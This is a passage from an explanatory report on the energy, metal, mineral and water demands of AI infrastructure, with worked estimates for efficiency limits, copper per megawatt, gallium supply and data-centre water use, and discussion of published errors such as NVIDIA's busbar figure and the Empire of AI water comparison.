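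These numbers don't support a single value for *e*, but they are consistent with a market where price cuts alone have a moderate effect and new abilities have a large one. Efficiency also contributes to the second effect, because an agent that reads and rewrites its work a hundred times is affordable only when each pass is cheap. Chip sales reflect both effects. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If energy efficiency improves by 40% a year, the electrical power needed to run those chips still grows about 1.8-fold a year.

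### How far efficiency can go

Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing information, which the physicist Rolf Landauer worked out in 1961. A stored bit can be in either of two states. Erasing it puts it in one known state, whatever it was before, so the memory has half as many possible states. That lowers its entropy, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the surroundings to gain at least as much. They gain it as heat:

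E = kT ln 2

Here *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and *T* is the temperature. At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits. Cooling the chip lowers the minimum, but even a perfect refrigerator would use all the energy that cooling saved.

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a research note from the think tank Forethought, used this to calculate a limit for AI chips. They start from about 10¹³ operations (multiplications or additions) per joule in February 2025. Citing Epoch AI, they estimate that efficiency could improve about 200-fold within present chip technology, to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule. They base the ultimate limit on the number of bits each operation erases. An operation on 8-bit numbers takes in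 two numbers and produces one, so it erases 8 bits, which they round up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10²⁰ erased bits per joule, the limit is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, 3 million times the starting figure.

The assumption of 10 erasures per operation is the weakest part of this estimate. An ordinary 8-bit multiplier contains hundreds of logic gates, most of which discard information. With 1,000 erasures per operation, the room for improvement shrinks to 4.5 orders of magnitude. The calculation also leaves out the energy needed to move numbers between memory and processor, which the IEA says is a growing share of the total. Switches that have to be fast and reliable need more energy than Landauer's minimum. However, a reversible computer, which keeps enough information to run every step backwards, could in principle avoid erasing bits and use less energy than this minimum,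 though no commercial AI chip works that way.

The starting figure was generous too. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule for NVIDIA's H100, then a standard AI chip. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed, so the figure for 8-bit operations is about 3 × 10¹² per joule.

NVIDIA's top data centre chip of 2026, Rubin, has a peak speed of 5 × 10¹⁶ operations per second with 4-bit numbers. If it draws about 2 kilowatts, it performs 2.5 × 10¹³ operations per joule. It performs at most half as many with 8-bit numbers, so 10¹³ operations per joule is roughly right for the best chips now. Real work rarely keeps any chip fully busy, so actual speeds are usually below the peak. Rubin's peak speed also assumes that the chip can skip some of the zeros in its data.

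If efficiency improved by 40% a year, chipmakers would use up the 200-fold improvement in about 16 years and reach Forethought's version of Landauer's limit in 44. The IEA says hardware gains are already slowing.

### The brain as a comparison

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 5 megawatt-hours over 30 years. Davidson and colleagues assume that a lifetime of human learning takes 10²⁴ operations. On these figures, the brain performs about 5 × 10¹³ operations per joule, only about five times as many as a 2026 chip. This comparison is very rough, because neurons do not multiply numbers and estimates of the equivalent computing differ enormously.

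The brain's larger advantage is that it learns more from each operation. Before GPT-6 existed, Davidson and colleagues assumed that training it would take 10²⁹ operations. At 10¹³ operations per joule, that would use 2.8 TWh, about 500,000 times as much energy as a human brain uses in 30 years. Some of the difference arises because a model learns far more subjects than any person does. Still, the brain shows that a physical system can learn to do difficult work with very little energy.

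The brain is unlikely to be the best possible design. It evolved through blind search, it has to fit inside a skull, and people spend little of their lives in focused study. For these reasons, Davidson and colleagues think software could improve on the brain's learning efficiency by another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude, though such a wide range is little more than a guess.

Even matching the brain's energy efficiency would not cap AI's electricity use, because a company can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for and find work for. The brains of 8 billion people together use 0.16 TW, which is more than the smallest reference size. At 20 watts each, 1 TW could run 50 billion artificial equivalents, about six for every person alive.

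### Computing per watt and watts wanted

Efficiency determines how much computing a given amount of power can buy:

| Efficiency | Operations per joule | Operations per second from 1 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Best chips now, 8-bit, approximate | 10¹³ | 10²⁵ |
| Human brain, on Forethought's assumption | 5 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| Limit of present chip technology | 2 × 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10²⁷ |
| Landauer's limit, 1,000 erasures per operation | 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3 × 10²⁹ |
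| Landauer's limit, 10 erasures per operation | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 3 × 10³¹ |

At Landauer's limit with 10 erasures, all the computing that 1 TW can power today would need only about 0.3 megawatts, less than one large wind turbine can produce. Whether AI's owners would then stop using the rest of the power depends on how much more computing they could sell. So far they have wanted both more computing and greater efficiency. When OpenAI announced that it had cut the cost of serving one of its models by 20%, it wrote that meeting demand "requires both more compute and more productive compute".

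## The metals and minerals in AI hardware and its power supply

A one-gigawatt AI campus contains about 39,000 tonnes of copper, of which at most a tenth is in the AI processors. Most of the rest is in the equipment that brings electricity to the processors and carries heat away. Power plants and grid lines outside the campus require additional copper. However, the best measurements are of the processors.

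### Inside one processor

Falk, Corrêa and colleagues (2025), in *From FLOPs to Footprints*, took apart an A100, the NVIDIA graphics processing unit (GPU) that many companies used to train AI models in the early 2020s. Its silicon processor and memory sit in one package on a circuit board, with power regulators around them and a heavy heat sink on top. The team ground up the parts, heated them to 500°C to drive off the plastic, and dissolved samples of about a gram in hot acid under pressure. They used three acid treatments, including one for silver and one for elements that are hard to dissolve, such as silicon. They then fed the solutions into a plasma, where each element gives off light at its own wavelengths, and measured the brightness of that light to work out how much of each element was present.

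Analysis of the hardware found 32 elements with a total mass of 1.5 kg, about 90% of it heavy metals. Copper accounted for 1,374 grams, followed by iron (46 grams), tin (20), silicon (13) and nickel (11). There were only 0.55 grams of silver and 0.04 grams of gold. Nearly all the copper was in the heat sink, which was 98% copper. The processor and memory package, which does all the computing, weighed about 13 grams.

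To find how much metal it takes to train a model, Falk and colleagues calculate how many GPUs the training would wear out:

GPUs = training operations ÷ (peak operations per year × lifetime in years × utilisation)

mass of an element = GPUs × mass of that element in one GPU

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training, typically 20% to 60%. An A100 can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or 9.8 × 10²¹ a year. OpenAI has not published how many operations it used to train GPT-4, so the calculation uses an outside estimate of 1.73 × 10²⁵. With a one-year lifetime and 35% utilisation, the training uses up 5,029 GPUs. The range is 1,174 GPUs (three years, 50% utilisation) to 8,800 (one year, 20%). With a five-year lifetime and 60% utilisation, the figure falls to 587.

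These numbers measure how much of the GPUs' working lives is used up, not how many GPUs are installed. GPT-4 reportedly trained on about 25,000 A100s for 90 to 100 days, which used up roughly 13% of their working lives if they lasted two years. The estimate of GPT-4's operations is also a large source of uncertainty. Falk and colleagues list five possible designs for the model, and the most demanding needs 26 times as many operations as the least.

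The paper's abstract gives a range of 1,174 to 8,800 GPUs and "up to 7 tons of toxic elements", but the 7 tonnes are for 5,029 GPUs. At 1.39 kg of these elements per GPU, 8,800 GPUs would contain about 12 tonnes. The 5,029 GPUs contain about 3 kg of lead and 6.9 tonnes of copper, which makes up almost 99% of the material counted as toxic. The world's mines produce that much copper in about ten seconds. Copper does pollute soil and water around mines, but it is also commonly used in household water pipes, so the total is a poor guide to how dangerous the waste is.

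The method doesn't count the rock that miners dig up to get the metal (the amount depends on the ore grade) or the losses in refining and manufacturing. It also leaves out servers, networks, cooling and power equipment. Falk and colleagues therefore describe their results as lower bounds.

The estimate also depends on which training runs are included. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on a family of small Portuguese language models, applied the same method to ten training runs and estimated 0.307 kg of copper. Including the training of the three existing models the team built on added 106 kg to the total.

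### Metal and carbon come from different parts

Life-cycle studies of AI chips mostly report greenhouse gas emissions, and these come mainly from the silicon. NVIDIA's *Product Carbon Footprint (PCF) Summary for HGX H100* covers a board with eight H100 GPUs. Making the board emits 1,312 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent, or 164 kg per GPU. Memory accounts for 42% of this, processors and other chips for 25%, and cooling parts for 18%.

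In *The Rising Unsustainability of AI Graphics Cards Production*, Morand, Névéol and Ligozat (2026) modelled the emissions from making NVIDIA's workstation cards released since 2013 and found that they rose from around 50 kg to around 200 kg per card. Their estimate for the H100 is 225 kg, which is higher than NVIDIA's mainly because they attribute far more emissions to memory. In *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) report that Google's figures for its own AI chips range from 208 to 585 kg.

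Morand and colleagues also estimated metal depletion, which weights each metal by its rarity. Nearly all of it came from the heat sink, circuit board and casing. The estimate stayed almost constant over the years because the model uses the same three parts, based on the A100, for every card. A French government study that examined cards separately found less than half as much depletion for the L4, a small card from 2023.

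Making the hardware usually causes less than half of AI's emissions. Schön and colleagues cite shares of 22% for the development of BLOOM, an open language model, and 11% for a model from the French company Mistral. The share rises as electricity gets cleaner.

### Servers, buildings and the power system

A standard server weighs 15.8 kg, including 12.3 kg of iron and steel, 1.4 kg of aluminium and 1 kg of copper, according to figures cited by Schön and colleagues. AI servers contain more copper because they carry larger currents and produce more heat. An NVIDIA rack with 72 processor units draws 120 kilowatts, weighs over 3,000 pounds (1.4 tonnes) and has more than 5,000 copper cables, according to The Next Platform. That is 11 tonnes of hardware per megawatt. NVIDIA's eight-GPU board weighs 24 kg and typically draws 5.6 kilowatts, which is 4.3 tonnes per megawatt. If the board has as high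 a share of copper as the A100 GPU, it contains about 4 tonnes of copper per megawatt.

The rest of the data centre outweighs the servers. In *Metals at scale for AI at scale*, a World Economic Forum article, Allgood and Hulak (2025) estimate that each megawatt of data centre capacity takes 60 to 75 tonnes of minerals, mainly in power and cooling systems. Electricity passes through transformers, switches, backup batteries and long runs of cable before it reaches a server. Operators also install spares. Some install one more unit of each essential type than they need, and others install two complete sets.

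Estimates of copper per megawatt vary widely, partly because sites differ in how much backup equipment they have and estimates differ in whether they include nearby power connections. S&P Global's *Copper in the Age of AI* (2026) gives 47 tonnes per megawatt for AI training centres in China, where operators often double their equipment, and 39 tonnes elsewhere. Conventional data centres need 32 to 36 tonnes, and cryptocurrency sites, which have no backup, need 21. Microsoft's 80-megawatt site in Chicago used 26 tonnes per megawatt including its nearby power connections and about 12 without them, according to Allgood and Hulak.

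The power plants and grids that supply data centres also need copper. S&P Global expects them to need 1.0 million tonnes in 2040, half for renewable power and half for power lines. It expects about 36 GW of new data centres that year, so this is 28 tonnes per megawatt. The 14 tonnes for renewable power is plausible, because solar farms contain 2.2 tonnes of copper per megawatt of peak capacity. If they average a fifth of their peak output, each megawatt of steady supply takes 11 tonnes, not counting batteries. Fossil-fuel plants contain only 3.3 tonnes per megawatt.

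Overhead power lines are mostly aluminium, so counting only copper understates the grid's share of metal demand. Wood Mackenzie's *Data centre metals demand* concludes that metal demand is growing mainly outside the data centre. The headline estimate in Press Portal's *Report Finds Grid Upgrades Drive Three to Four Times More Aluminium and Copper Demand* (2026) compares that demand with estimates based only on servers.

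### A bill of materials for one gigawatt

No company has published a full list of the materials in a one-gigawatt AI campus, but a rough one is possible. For copper, it uses S&P Global's figure of 39 tonnes per megawatt.

Press Portal reports that data centres' own demand for aluminium will peak at 0.6 to 0.9 million tonnes a year. Dividing by the 30 GW that S&P Global expects the world to add each year gives 20 to 30 tonnes per megawatt. About 55% of the aluminium goes into cooling systems and 25% into racks and enclosures.

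The amounts of steel and concrete depend on floor area, which is assumed here to be 400,000 square metres. Allgood and Hulak's examples of large sites imply about 120 to 130 kg of steel per square metre. Xpert.Digital's figures for small data centres imply 150 to 200 kg of steel and about one cubic metre of concrete per square metre of floor. The concrete figure has the weakest support of all and could be too low for AI, since heavy racks require thicker floors.

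| Material | Central estimate for 1 GW | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 960,000 tonnes | Unknown |
| Structural steel | 60,000 tonnes | 26,000 to 80,000 tonnes |
| Copper | 39,000 tonnes | 12,000 to 47,000 tonnes |
| Aluminium | 25,000 tonnes | 20,000 to 30,000 tonnes |
| Copper in the power supply | 28,000 tonnes | Depends on power source and distance |

The low figure for steel is based on an estimate by the German research institute Öko-Institut, reported by Xpert.Digital, that the expansion of AI data centres to 2030 would take 920,000 tonnes of steel. The IEA expects AI-focused centres to add 36 GW of average demand between 2025 and 2030, so the estimate works out to about 26,000 tonnes per gigawatt.

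Copper and aluminium alone come to 64 tonnes per megawatt, which is within Allgood and Hulak's range of 60 to 75 for all minerals, so their range probably leaves out the building's frame and foundations. Concrete makes up almost nine-tenths of the campus's mass, but it is cheap and its ingredients are abundant. Schön and colleagues report that, in Mistral's life-cycle study, data centre construction accounted for only 1.5% of the model's impact on raw materials.

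### A mistake of 2,500 times

A bill of materials also helps catch errors. In May 2025, NVIDIA published an article in favour of distributing power inside data centres at 800 volts instead of 54. The version that AIwire (2025) reproduced said that the busbars (the thick copper bars that carry current inside racks) in a one-gigawatt data centre could need "up to half a million tons of copper". That would be 500 tonnes per megawatt, about 13 times S&P Global's figure for everything in the data centre. It would also be 2% of the copper mined worldwide in a year.

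The same article said that a one-megawatt rack needs up to 200 kg of busbar. A thousand such racks need 200,000 kg, or 200 tonnes, so the published total was 2,500 times too high. Hackaday's *Size (and Units) Really Do Matter* suggests that someone converted 200 tonnes to 440,000 pounds, rounded it up to half a million, and then wrote "tons" instead of "pounds". NVIDIA now gives the figure as 200,000 kg.

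Falk and colleagues made a smaller mistake of the same kind. Their table gives 0.0238 grams of beryllium per GPU, but their text gives a thousandth of that, probably because someone labelled a figure in kilograms as grams. Neither mistake affects its source's main argument, but anyone who multiplied the wrong busbar figure by 100 campuses would conclude that busbars alone need more than two years of the world's copper.

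Power is voltage times current, so a higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, which thinner conductors can carry. NVIDIA estimates that 800-volt distribution between racks needs 45% less copper than today's 415-volt system. S&P Global expects optical fibre to replace some of the copper cables between racks, saving another 4 to 5 tonnes of copper per megawatt. For such reasons, the Reuters columnist Andy Home doubts in *AI may not be the demand booster copper bulls expect* that copper demand will rise in proportion to computing power.

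### From one gigawatt to 100 terawatts

The world produces about 23 million tonnes of copper from mines each year, 70 million tonnes of new aluminium, 1.9 billion tonnes of steel and 4 billion tonnes of cement. If a cubic metre of concrete contains 300 kg of cement, the one-gigawatt campus needs 120,000 tonnes of cement. The table shows how many years of current world output it would take to build AI at each of the reference sizes:

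| Material | 0.1 TW | 1 TW | 10 TW | 100 TW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper, data centres only | 0.17 years | 1.7 years | 17 years | 170 years |
| Copper, with power supply | 0.29 years | 2.9 years | 29 years | 290 years |
| Aluminium, data centres only | 0.04 years | 0.4 years | 4 years | 36 years |
| Steel, buildings only | 0.003 years | 0.03 years | 0.3 years | 3 years |
| Cement, buildings only | 0.003 years | 0.03 years | 0.3 years | 3 years |

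These figures assume that data centres run at full capacity. If they ran at 68% of capacity on average, as BloombergNEF's numbers imply, the data centre figures would be about 50% higher.

Copper is the first of these materials to become a problem. Building 1 TW of AI data centres and their power supply over 20 years would take about 15% of today's copper mine output each year. That is a large share, but mines could expand over that time. At 10 TW, the data centres and their power supply would contain about 670 million tonnes of copper, nearly as much as the 700 million tonnes that Hackaday says are now in circulation worldwide. With today's designs, building 10 TW would require an enormous expansion of mining or a switch to other materials such as aluminium.

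Current demand is far below these levels, and forecasters disagree about it. S&P Global puts copper demand from data centres and their power supply at 1.1 million tonnes in 2025 and 1.8 million in 2030. In 2025, the IEA forecast 512,000 tonnes for data centres in 2030, according to The Oregon Group. Morgan Stanley expected 740,000 tonnes in 2026, about 2.1% of world demand, according to SMM's *AI Data Centers as a "Super Engine" for 2026 Copper Demand* (2026). Much of the gap probably comes from how much grid and backup equipment each forecaster includes.

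S&P Global forecasts 2.5 million tonnes of copper for 2040, with a range of 1.7 to 2.7 million. That would be 6% of the 42 million tonnes it expects the world to use that year, a total given in The Northern Miner's *AI to boost copper demand 50% by 2040*.

Humanoid robots could add to the demand for copper. S&P Global estimates that each one contains 4 to 8 kg. A fleet that reached one billion robots in 2040 would need about 1.6 million tonnes of copper that year. A fleet that reached ten billion would need 16.5 million tonnes, more than two-thirds of what mines produce today.

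### How hardware lifetimes raise the flow

Once a fleet stops growing, the material it needs each year equals the material it contains divided by the equipment's lifetime. Estimates of how long GPUs last vary widely. Falk and colleagues use one to three years. They cite a study of 18,688 GPUs in a supercomputer, where failures that needed a repair or replacement came after about 2.8 years on average, and an unnamed Google engineer who gave three years as the maximum. They also mention reports of five to seven years, and Google's study of its own chips assumed six. Technicians can repair some failed GPUs, but owners may also retire working ones if newer GPUs do more computing with the same scarce electricity.

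Suppose AI uses 1 TW and its data centres contain 39 million tonnes of copper, including 4 million in processors. If everything except the processors lasts 20 years, replacing it takes 1.75 million tonnes of copper a year. Replacing the processors takes another 0.8 million tonnes a year if they last five years, 1.3 million if they last three, and 4 million if they last one. Processors would therefore account for 31% to 70% of the replacement flow, although they hold only about a tenth of the copper.

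The total is 2.6 to 5.8 million tonnes a year, or 11% to 25% of today's mine output. If the fleet also grew by 25% a year, expansion would take another 9.8 million tonnes. Longer hardware lives would therefore save a fast-growing AI industry much less metal than slower growth would.

### Gallium, germanium and other by-products

Some minerals are important to AI hardware even though it uses very little of them. Gallium goes into fast, efficient power converters and, with arsenic, into the lasers that send data through optical fibre. Germanium goes into the glass core of the fibre and into some light detectors. Replacing copper cables with fibre and switching to higher voltages may therefore reduce demand for copper but increase demand for gallium and germanium.

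The world produces less than 1,000 tonnes of gallium a year, almost all of it in China. It produces at most a few hundred tonnes of germanium, and China refines more than half of that. According to IEA figures reported by The Oregon Group, new data centres in 2030 will need gallium equal to 11% of world demand in 2024. The share is 3% for rare earths (metals used in strong magnets) and 2% for copper. If data centre construction were ten times larger, it would need more gallium than the whole world used in 2024.

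A higher price does little to increase supply in the short run because almost nobody mines gallium or germanium for its own sake. Gallium comes mostly from the liquid that refineries use to extract alumina, the raw material of aluminium, from bauxite ore. Germanium comes from zinc refining and coal ash. The supply of a by-product is

output of main product × amount of by-product it contains × share recovered

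The world produces roughly ten grams of gallium for every tonne of aluminium. The aluminium sells for thousands of dollars and the gallium for tens of dollars at most, so even if the price of gallium doubled, nobody would make more aluminium to get it. A higher price can raise only the share of gallium that refineries recover. That share could grow a lot, because most refineries have no equipment for extracting gallium, but installing it takes time and money. Investors also worry that the price will fall again before they have earned back their costs.

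Gallium and germanium prices rose by 25% to 30% after China restricted exports, according to Allgood and Hulak. Home considers these metals more likely than copper to delay data centre construction. But the tonnages are so small that a few new extraction plants could ease a shortage, whereas easing a copper shortage would require many large mines.

Falk and colleagues' list of 32 elements does not include gallium, even though they designed one of their acid treatments to detect it. Most of a data centre's gallium is probably in its power and network equipment, so a count based on processors would miss it.

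### Discarded hardware

At 11 tonnes per megawatt, 1 TW of AI would use about 11 million tonnes of racks. Replacing them every five years would create about 2.3 million tonnes of electronic waste a year, and replacing them every three years would create 3.8 million. The world discards roughly 60 million tonnes of electronics a year, so 1 TW of AI would add about 4% to 6%. At 10 TW, AI would add between a third and two-thirds of today's total.

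AI processors are better scrap than most electronics. The A100's heat sink is 1.3 kg of nearly pure copper, which a worker can remove and sell. Smelters can recover most of the copper, gold, silver and palladium from circuit boards. A standard server contains about 1.2 grams of gold, or 76 grams per tonne, far more than most gold ore.

Smelters recover much less of the other elements. Gallium, tantalum and rare earths mostly end up in the slag, where they are too dilute to be worth extracting. To recycle these elements, workers have to remove the parts that contain them before smelting, as in a pilot project by Microsoft and the disk maker Western Digital to recover rare-earth magnets from hard drives.

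Even perfect recycling could not supply a fast-growing industry, because the equipment that companies discard today comes from a time when they bought much less. If purchases grow by a fraction *g* each year and equipment lasts *L* years, then

discarded equipment ÷ new purchases = 1 ÷ (1 + g)^L

If deployment grows 30% a year and servers last five years, discarded servers contain 27% of the metal that new ones need. For power and cooling equipment that lasts 20 years, the share is 0.5%.

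## The water and land that AI infrastructure needs

A one-gigawatt AI campus with evaporative cooling consumes about 12 billion litres of water a year on site, and the power plants that supply it may consume three times as much. Other cooling systems use almost no water on site but more electricity. Generating power also takes up most of the land. A solar farm that could run the campus would cover about twenty times the area of the campus.

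### Where the water goes

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data centre turns into heat. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, describes three loops that remove this heat. The first uses air or liquid to carry it away from the chips, the second carries it across the building, and the third releases it outdoors. The third loop uses most of the water. In a cooling tower, warm water falls through a stream of air and some of it evaporates. Evaporating a litre absorbs about 0.68 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of heat, so removing 1 kWh entirely by evaporation takes about 1.5 litres. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so operators regularly drain some and replace it. The drained water counts as withdrawal but not as consumption.

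A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outside air over pipes of hot liquid, and nothing evaporates.

Companies often describe their AI data centres as "closed-loop", which can mislead. The term usually means that the same liquid circulates past the chips, but the heat may still leave through a cooling tower that evaporates water. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Small Bottle, Big Pipe*, describe a closed-loop campus that has secured 30 million litres a day for evaporative cooling in the hottest weather. Filling the loops takes very little water. Masanet estimates 0.5 to 1.5 million litres for the chilled-water loop of a 100-megawatt data centre, which is what three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

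Many power plants that make steam also evaporate water in their own cooling towers. Chip factories rinse silicon wafers with extremely pure water. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, uses roughly 100 billion litres of water a year for all its customers. Companies' reported water figures typically leave out both power generation and chipmaking, according to *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI* (Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi, 2026). Han and colleagues cite a study in which the supply chain accounted for over 99% of one large technology company's water footprint, but note that such data are often incomplete.

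### One campus, two ways to cool it

Analysts estimate the water for cooling and power together with one formula:

water = IT energy × (litres per kWh on site + overhead ratio × litres per kWh of generation)

IT energy is the electricity that the computing equipment uses. The overhead ratio (total electricity divided by IT energy) applies only to the second term, because engineers already measure on-site water per kWh of IT energy.

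Suppose a campus's computing equipment uses 8 TWh a year and the overhead ratio is 1.1. The campus then uses 8.8 TWh a year, an average of one gigawatt. In *An example of what I consider a misleading article about AI*, the writer Andy Masley quotes the Berkeley laboratory's average of 4.52 litres of water per kWh for generating the electricity that American data centres use. Han and colleagues compare two data centres that one company runs in Nevada, and the one that mostly avoids evaporative cooling has an overhead ratio 6.4% to 10.2% higher than the one that relies on it. An 8% increase for dry cooling would raise the campus's ratio from 1.1 to 1.19.

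| | Evaporative cooling | Closed loop with dry coolers |
|---|---|---|
| Total electricity | 8.8 TWh | 9.5 TWh |
| Water consumed on site | 12 billion litres | Almost none |
| Water consumed by power plants | 40 billion litres | 43 billion litres |
| Total water consumed | 52 billion litres | 43 billion litres |

Dry cooling adds 0.7 TWh a year to this campus's electricity use, which costs about $58 million at 8 cents per kWh. Generating that electricity takes water, but dry cooling still uses less water overall than a cooling tower unless the power plants consume more than about 17 litres per kWh.

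Saving water this way also takes a lot of electricity. The campus uses about 60 kWh for each cubic metre it saves, while desalinating a cubic metre of seawater takes 3 or 4 kWh. Near a coast, a company could run cooling towers on desalinated water with less than a tenth of the electricity.

Doing without evaporative cooling raises electricity demand more in summer than it does on average over the year. One company told officials that evaporative cooling at its Louisiana campuses would cut electricity demand by 25% to 35% at times of peak load on the grid. On those figures, a campus that draws one gigawatt with evaporative cooling at peak times would need 1.3 to 1.5 gigawatts without it, while air conditioners elsewhere are also adding to demand.

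Newer AI hardware may shrink this trade-off. Masanet calculates that if chips can be cooled with liquid that arrives at 45°C, dry coolers can work without refrigeration until the outside air reaches about 40°C. Few places are hotter than that for long. However, Han and colleagues note that air still removes about 20% or more of the heat from liquid-cooled AI racks, and that air has to be much cooler than 45°C.

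### National and world totals

Han and colleagues collected 2024 data from five of the largest cloud companies and seven firms that rent out data centre space. The cloud companies consumed between 0.10 and 1.36 litres of water on site per kWh of IT energy. The twelve companies averaged 0.57 litres, well below the 1.5 in the example, mainly because many sites use outside air or dry coolers for much of the year. The five cloud companies account for about 86% of the US computing load in their category, and the seven rental firms for 22% in theirs. Scaling up each group to its full category gives about 80 billion litres, or 0.08 cubic kilometres (km³), for the country, excluding the smaller data centres that companies run for themselves.

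Published totals differ mostly because they count different things:

| Estimate | What it counts | Water per year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024, scaled up from Han and colleagues | Consumption on site | 0.08 km³ |
| United States, 2023, at 4.52 litres per kWh | Consumption by power plants | 0.8 km³ |
| United States, 2030, Han and colleagues | Consumption on site, if water per kWh stays at its 2024 level | 0.23 to 0.42 km³ |
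| World, 2025, UN University | Water footprint of the electricity | 4.5 km³ |
| World, 2027, Li and colleagues | Withdrawal for AI only, on site and by power plants | 4.2 to 6.6 km³ |

The last row comes from *Making AI Less Thirsty*, a 2023 paper by Pengfei Li and colleagues at the University of California, Riverside, that first drew wide attention to AI's water use. They applied the formula above to individual AI models, using local figures for cooling and power plants. For 2027, they multiplied a forecast of AI's electricity use, 85 to 134 TWh, by nearly 50 litres per kWh. Most of that water flows from a river or lake through a power plant and returns warmer. Their estimate of water consumption was about a tenth as large. The electricity forecast was too low, since AI-focused data centres already used about 150 TWh in 2025.

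The UN University figure in *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026) works out at 10 litres per kWh, more than twice the Berkeley average. Hydropower probably explains much of the gap. Water evaporates from reservoirs, and analysts have to decide how much of that water to attribute to electricity. They can count all of it or subtract what the valley lost to evaporation before the dam. They can then assign the result entirely to electricity or divide it among electricity, irrigation, flood control and recreation. In an American example that Masanet cites, these choices change the result from 84 litres per kWh to 4.3. A one-gigawatt campus on hydropower would therefore have an annual water footprint of either 740 billion or 38 billion litres, depending on the accounting method, even though the same amount of water evaporates.

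Masanet also shows how such choices add up. Taking the highest and lowest values from published American studies, he calculated what data centres and their power plants might consume in 2030:

- high: 612 TWh × (2.5 + 1.75 × 7.6) = 9.7 km³
- low: 295 TWh × (0.22 + 1.04 × 1.11) = 0.4 km³

The results differ by a factor of 24, and neither is a good forecast. The figure of 7.6 litres per kWh for generation uses data from 1995–2000, when the power supply was very different, and the 1.11 figure leaves out hydropower.

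Farming uses far more water than any of these totals. The US Geological Survey estimates that irrigation in the United States withdrew about 163 km³ in 2015. Data centres there withdrew about 0.1 km³ on site in 2024, using the same scaling as before. Worldwide, farms account for about 70% of the 4,000 km³ that people withdraw each year. If data centres everywhere matched the American companies' average, they would consume around 0.2 km³ a year on site, or 0.02% of all the water people consume.

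AI could consume a large share of the world's water only if it grew enormously and kept relying on evaporative cooling. At 1.5 litres per kWh, AI running at 1 TW would consume 12 km³ a year on site, or 1.2% of today's world consumption. At 10 TW it would consume 12%, and at 100 TW it would consume more than people now do for all purposes. Companies could avoid this by using dry coolers or seawater, so a shortage of fresh water would make AI's expansion more expensive but would not stop it.

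### Why a small share can strain one place

Water is heavy and cheap, so people rarely move it far, whereas electricity grids can carry power across a continent. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems, most of them small. Han and colleagues cite a 2006 survey, the latest of its kind, which found that systems serving 100,000 to 500,000 people had an average of 15 million litres a day of spare treatment capacity. Their study also includes requests for up to 30 million litres a day for each of two large campuses.

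One data centre campus in Virginia has an allocation of 7.6 million litres of water a day for its first phase, and the full campus could need four times as much. That would reportedly be about 30 times what the town's largest current user, a bottling plant, takes. According to county records, the expansion "will limit the water supply available" to the surrounding area and hold back other development there. The water authority would have to find a new source decades earlier than planned, and bringing one into service can take 20 years. If the campus averaged a sixth of its peak demand, it would withdraw 1.8 billion litres a year, about 0.00005% of the world's total withdrawals.

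Data centres strain water utilities in two ways. First, they evaporate about 75% of the water they take, compared with 12% for the average user of a public system, so much less of it returns to the river for people downstream. Second, their peak daily use is often six times the average, and sometimes more than ten times, because many sites evaporate water only on hot days, when rivers are low and gardens need watering. Utilities have to build pipes and treatment plants large enough for that peak.

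Han and colleagues estimate that data centres could account for 0.6% to 1.1% of the water that American public systems withdraw in 2030. But to meet peak demand, those systems would need to add 2.6 to 5.5 billion litres a day of capacity between 2024 and 2030, compared with New York City's average supply of 3.8 billion litres a day. The new capacity would be worth $7 billion to $58 billion, which is small compared with what companies spend on AI but large for a town. If water use per kWh fell by 10% a year, the systems would need to add only 0.9 to 2.3 billion litres a day.

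### The dispute over *Empire of AI*

*Empire of AI*, a 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao, said that a data centre Google had proposed in Cerrillos, near Santiago in Chile, could need "more than one thousand times" the water that the local population consumed (Undark, 2025). Hao (2025) has since corrected the comparison, which was 1,000 times too high because a Chilean government document had given residents' water use in litres when the figures were in cubic metres.

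Dividing the total by the population would have exposed the error. The document gave about 5.1 million "litres" a year for 88,000 people, which is 0.16 litres per person per day, less than a glass of water. If the total is read as cubic metres instead, each person uses 159 litres a day, which is normal for a city.

Google's application allowed for 169 litres of water a second, or 5.33 billion litres a year. That is 4.5% more than the 5.10 billion litres for the residents. In the corrected sentence, the data centre "could use more water" than the whole population.

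Masley, who had found the error, still objects. In *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, he puts the data centre's likely use at 0.22 times the city's, and at 3% of the municipal system that supplies it. He argues that no data centre regularly uses its full allowance and that average use is about 20% of it. Hao replies that researchers have not agreed on how far to discount the allowance, so choosing a figure would be speculation, and that companies can ask for more water later. Amazon asked to increase the allowance of three data centres in Aragon, Spain, by 48%, citing hotter weather.

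Masley is probably closer on yearly use. A site whose peak is six times its average uses 17% of its maximum over a year, close to his 20%. But utilities have to reserve enough capacity for the maximum. Companies' own predictions can also be far too low. Aczel and colleagues report that a Microsoft complex in the Netherlands used 84 million litres in 2021, a drought year, compared with earlier estimates of 12 to 20 million.

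Hao also corrected a sentence about the Riverside forecast for 2027. The book originally said that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water. Hao changed "consume" to "use" because the forecast was for water withdrawal.

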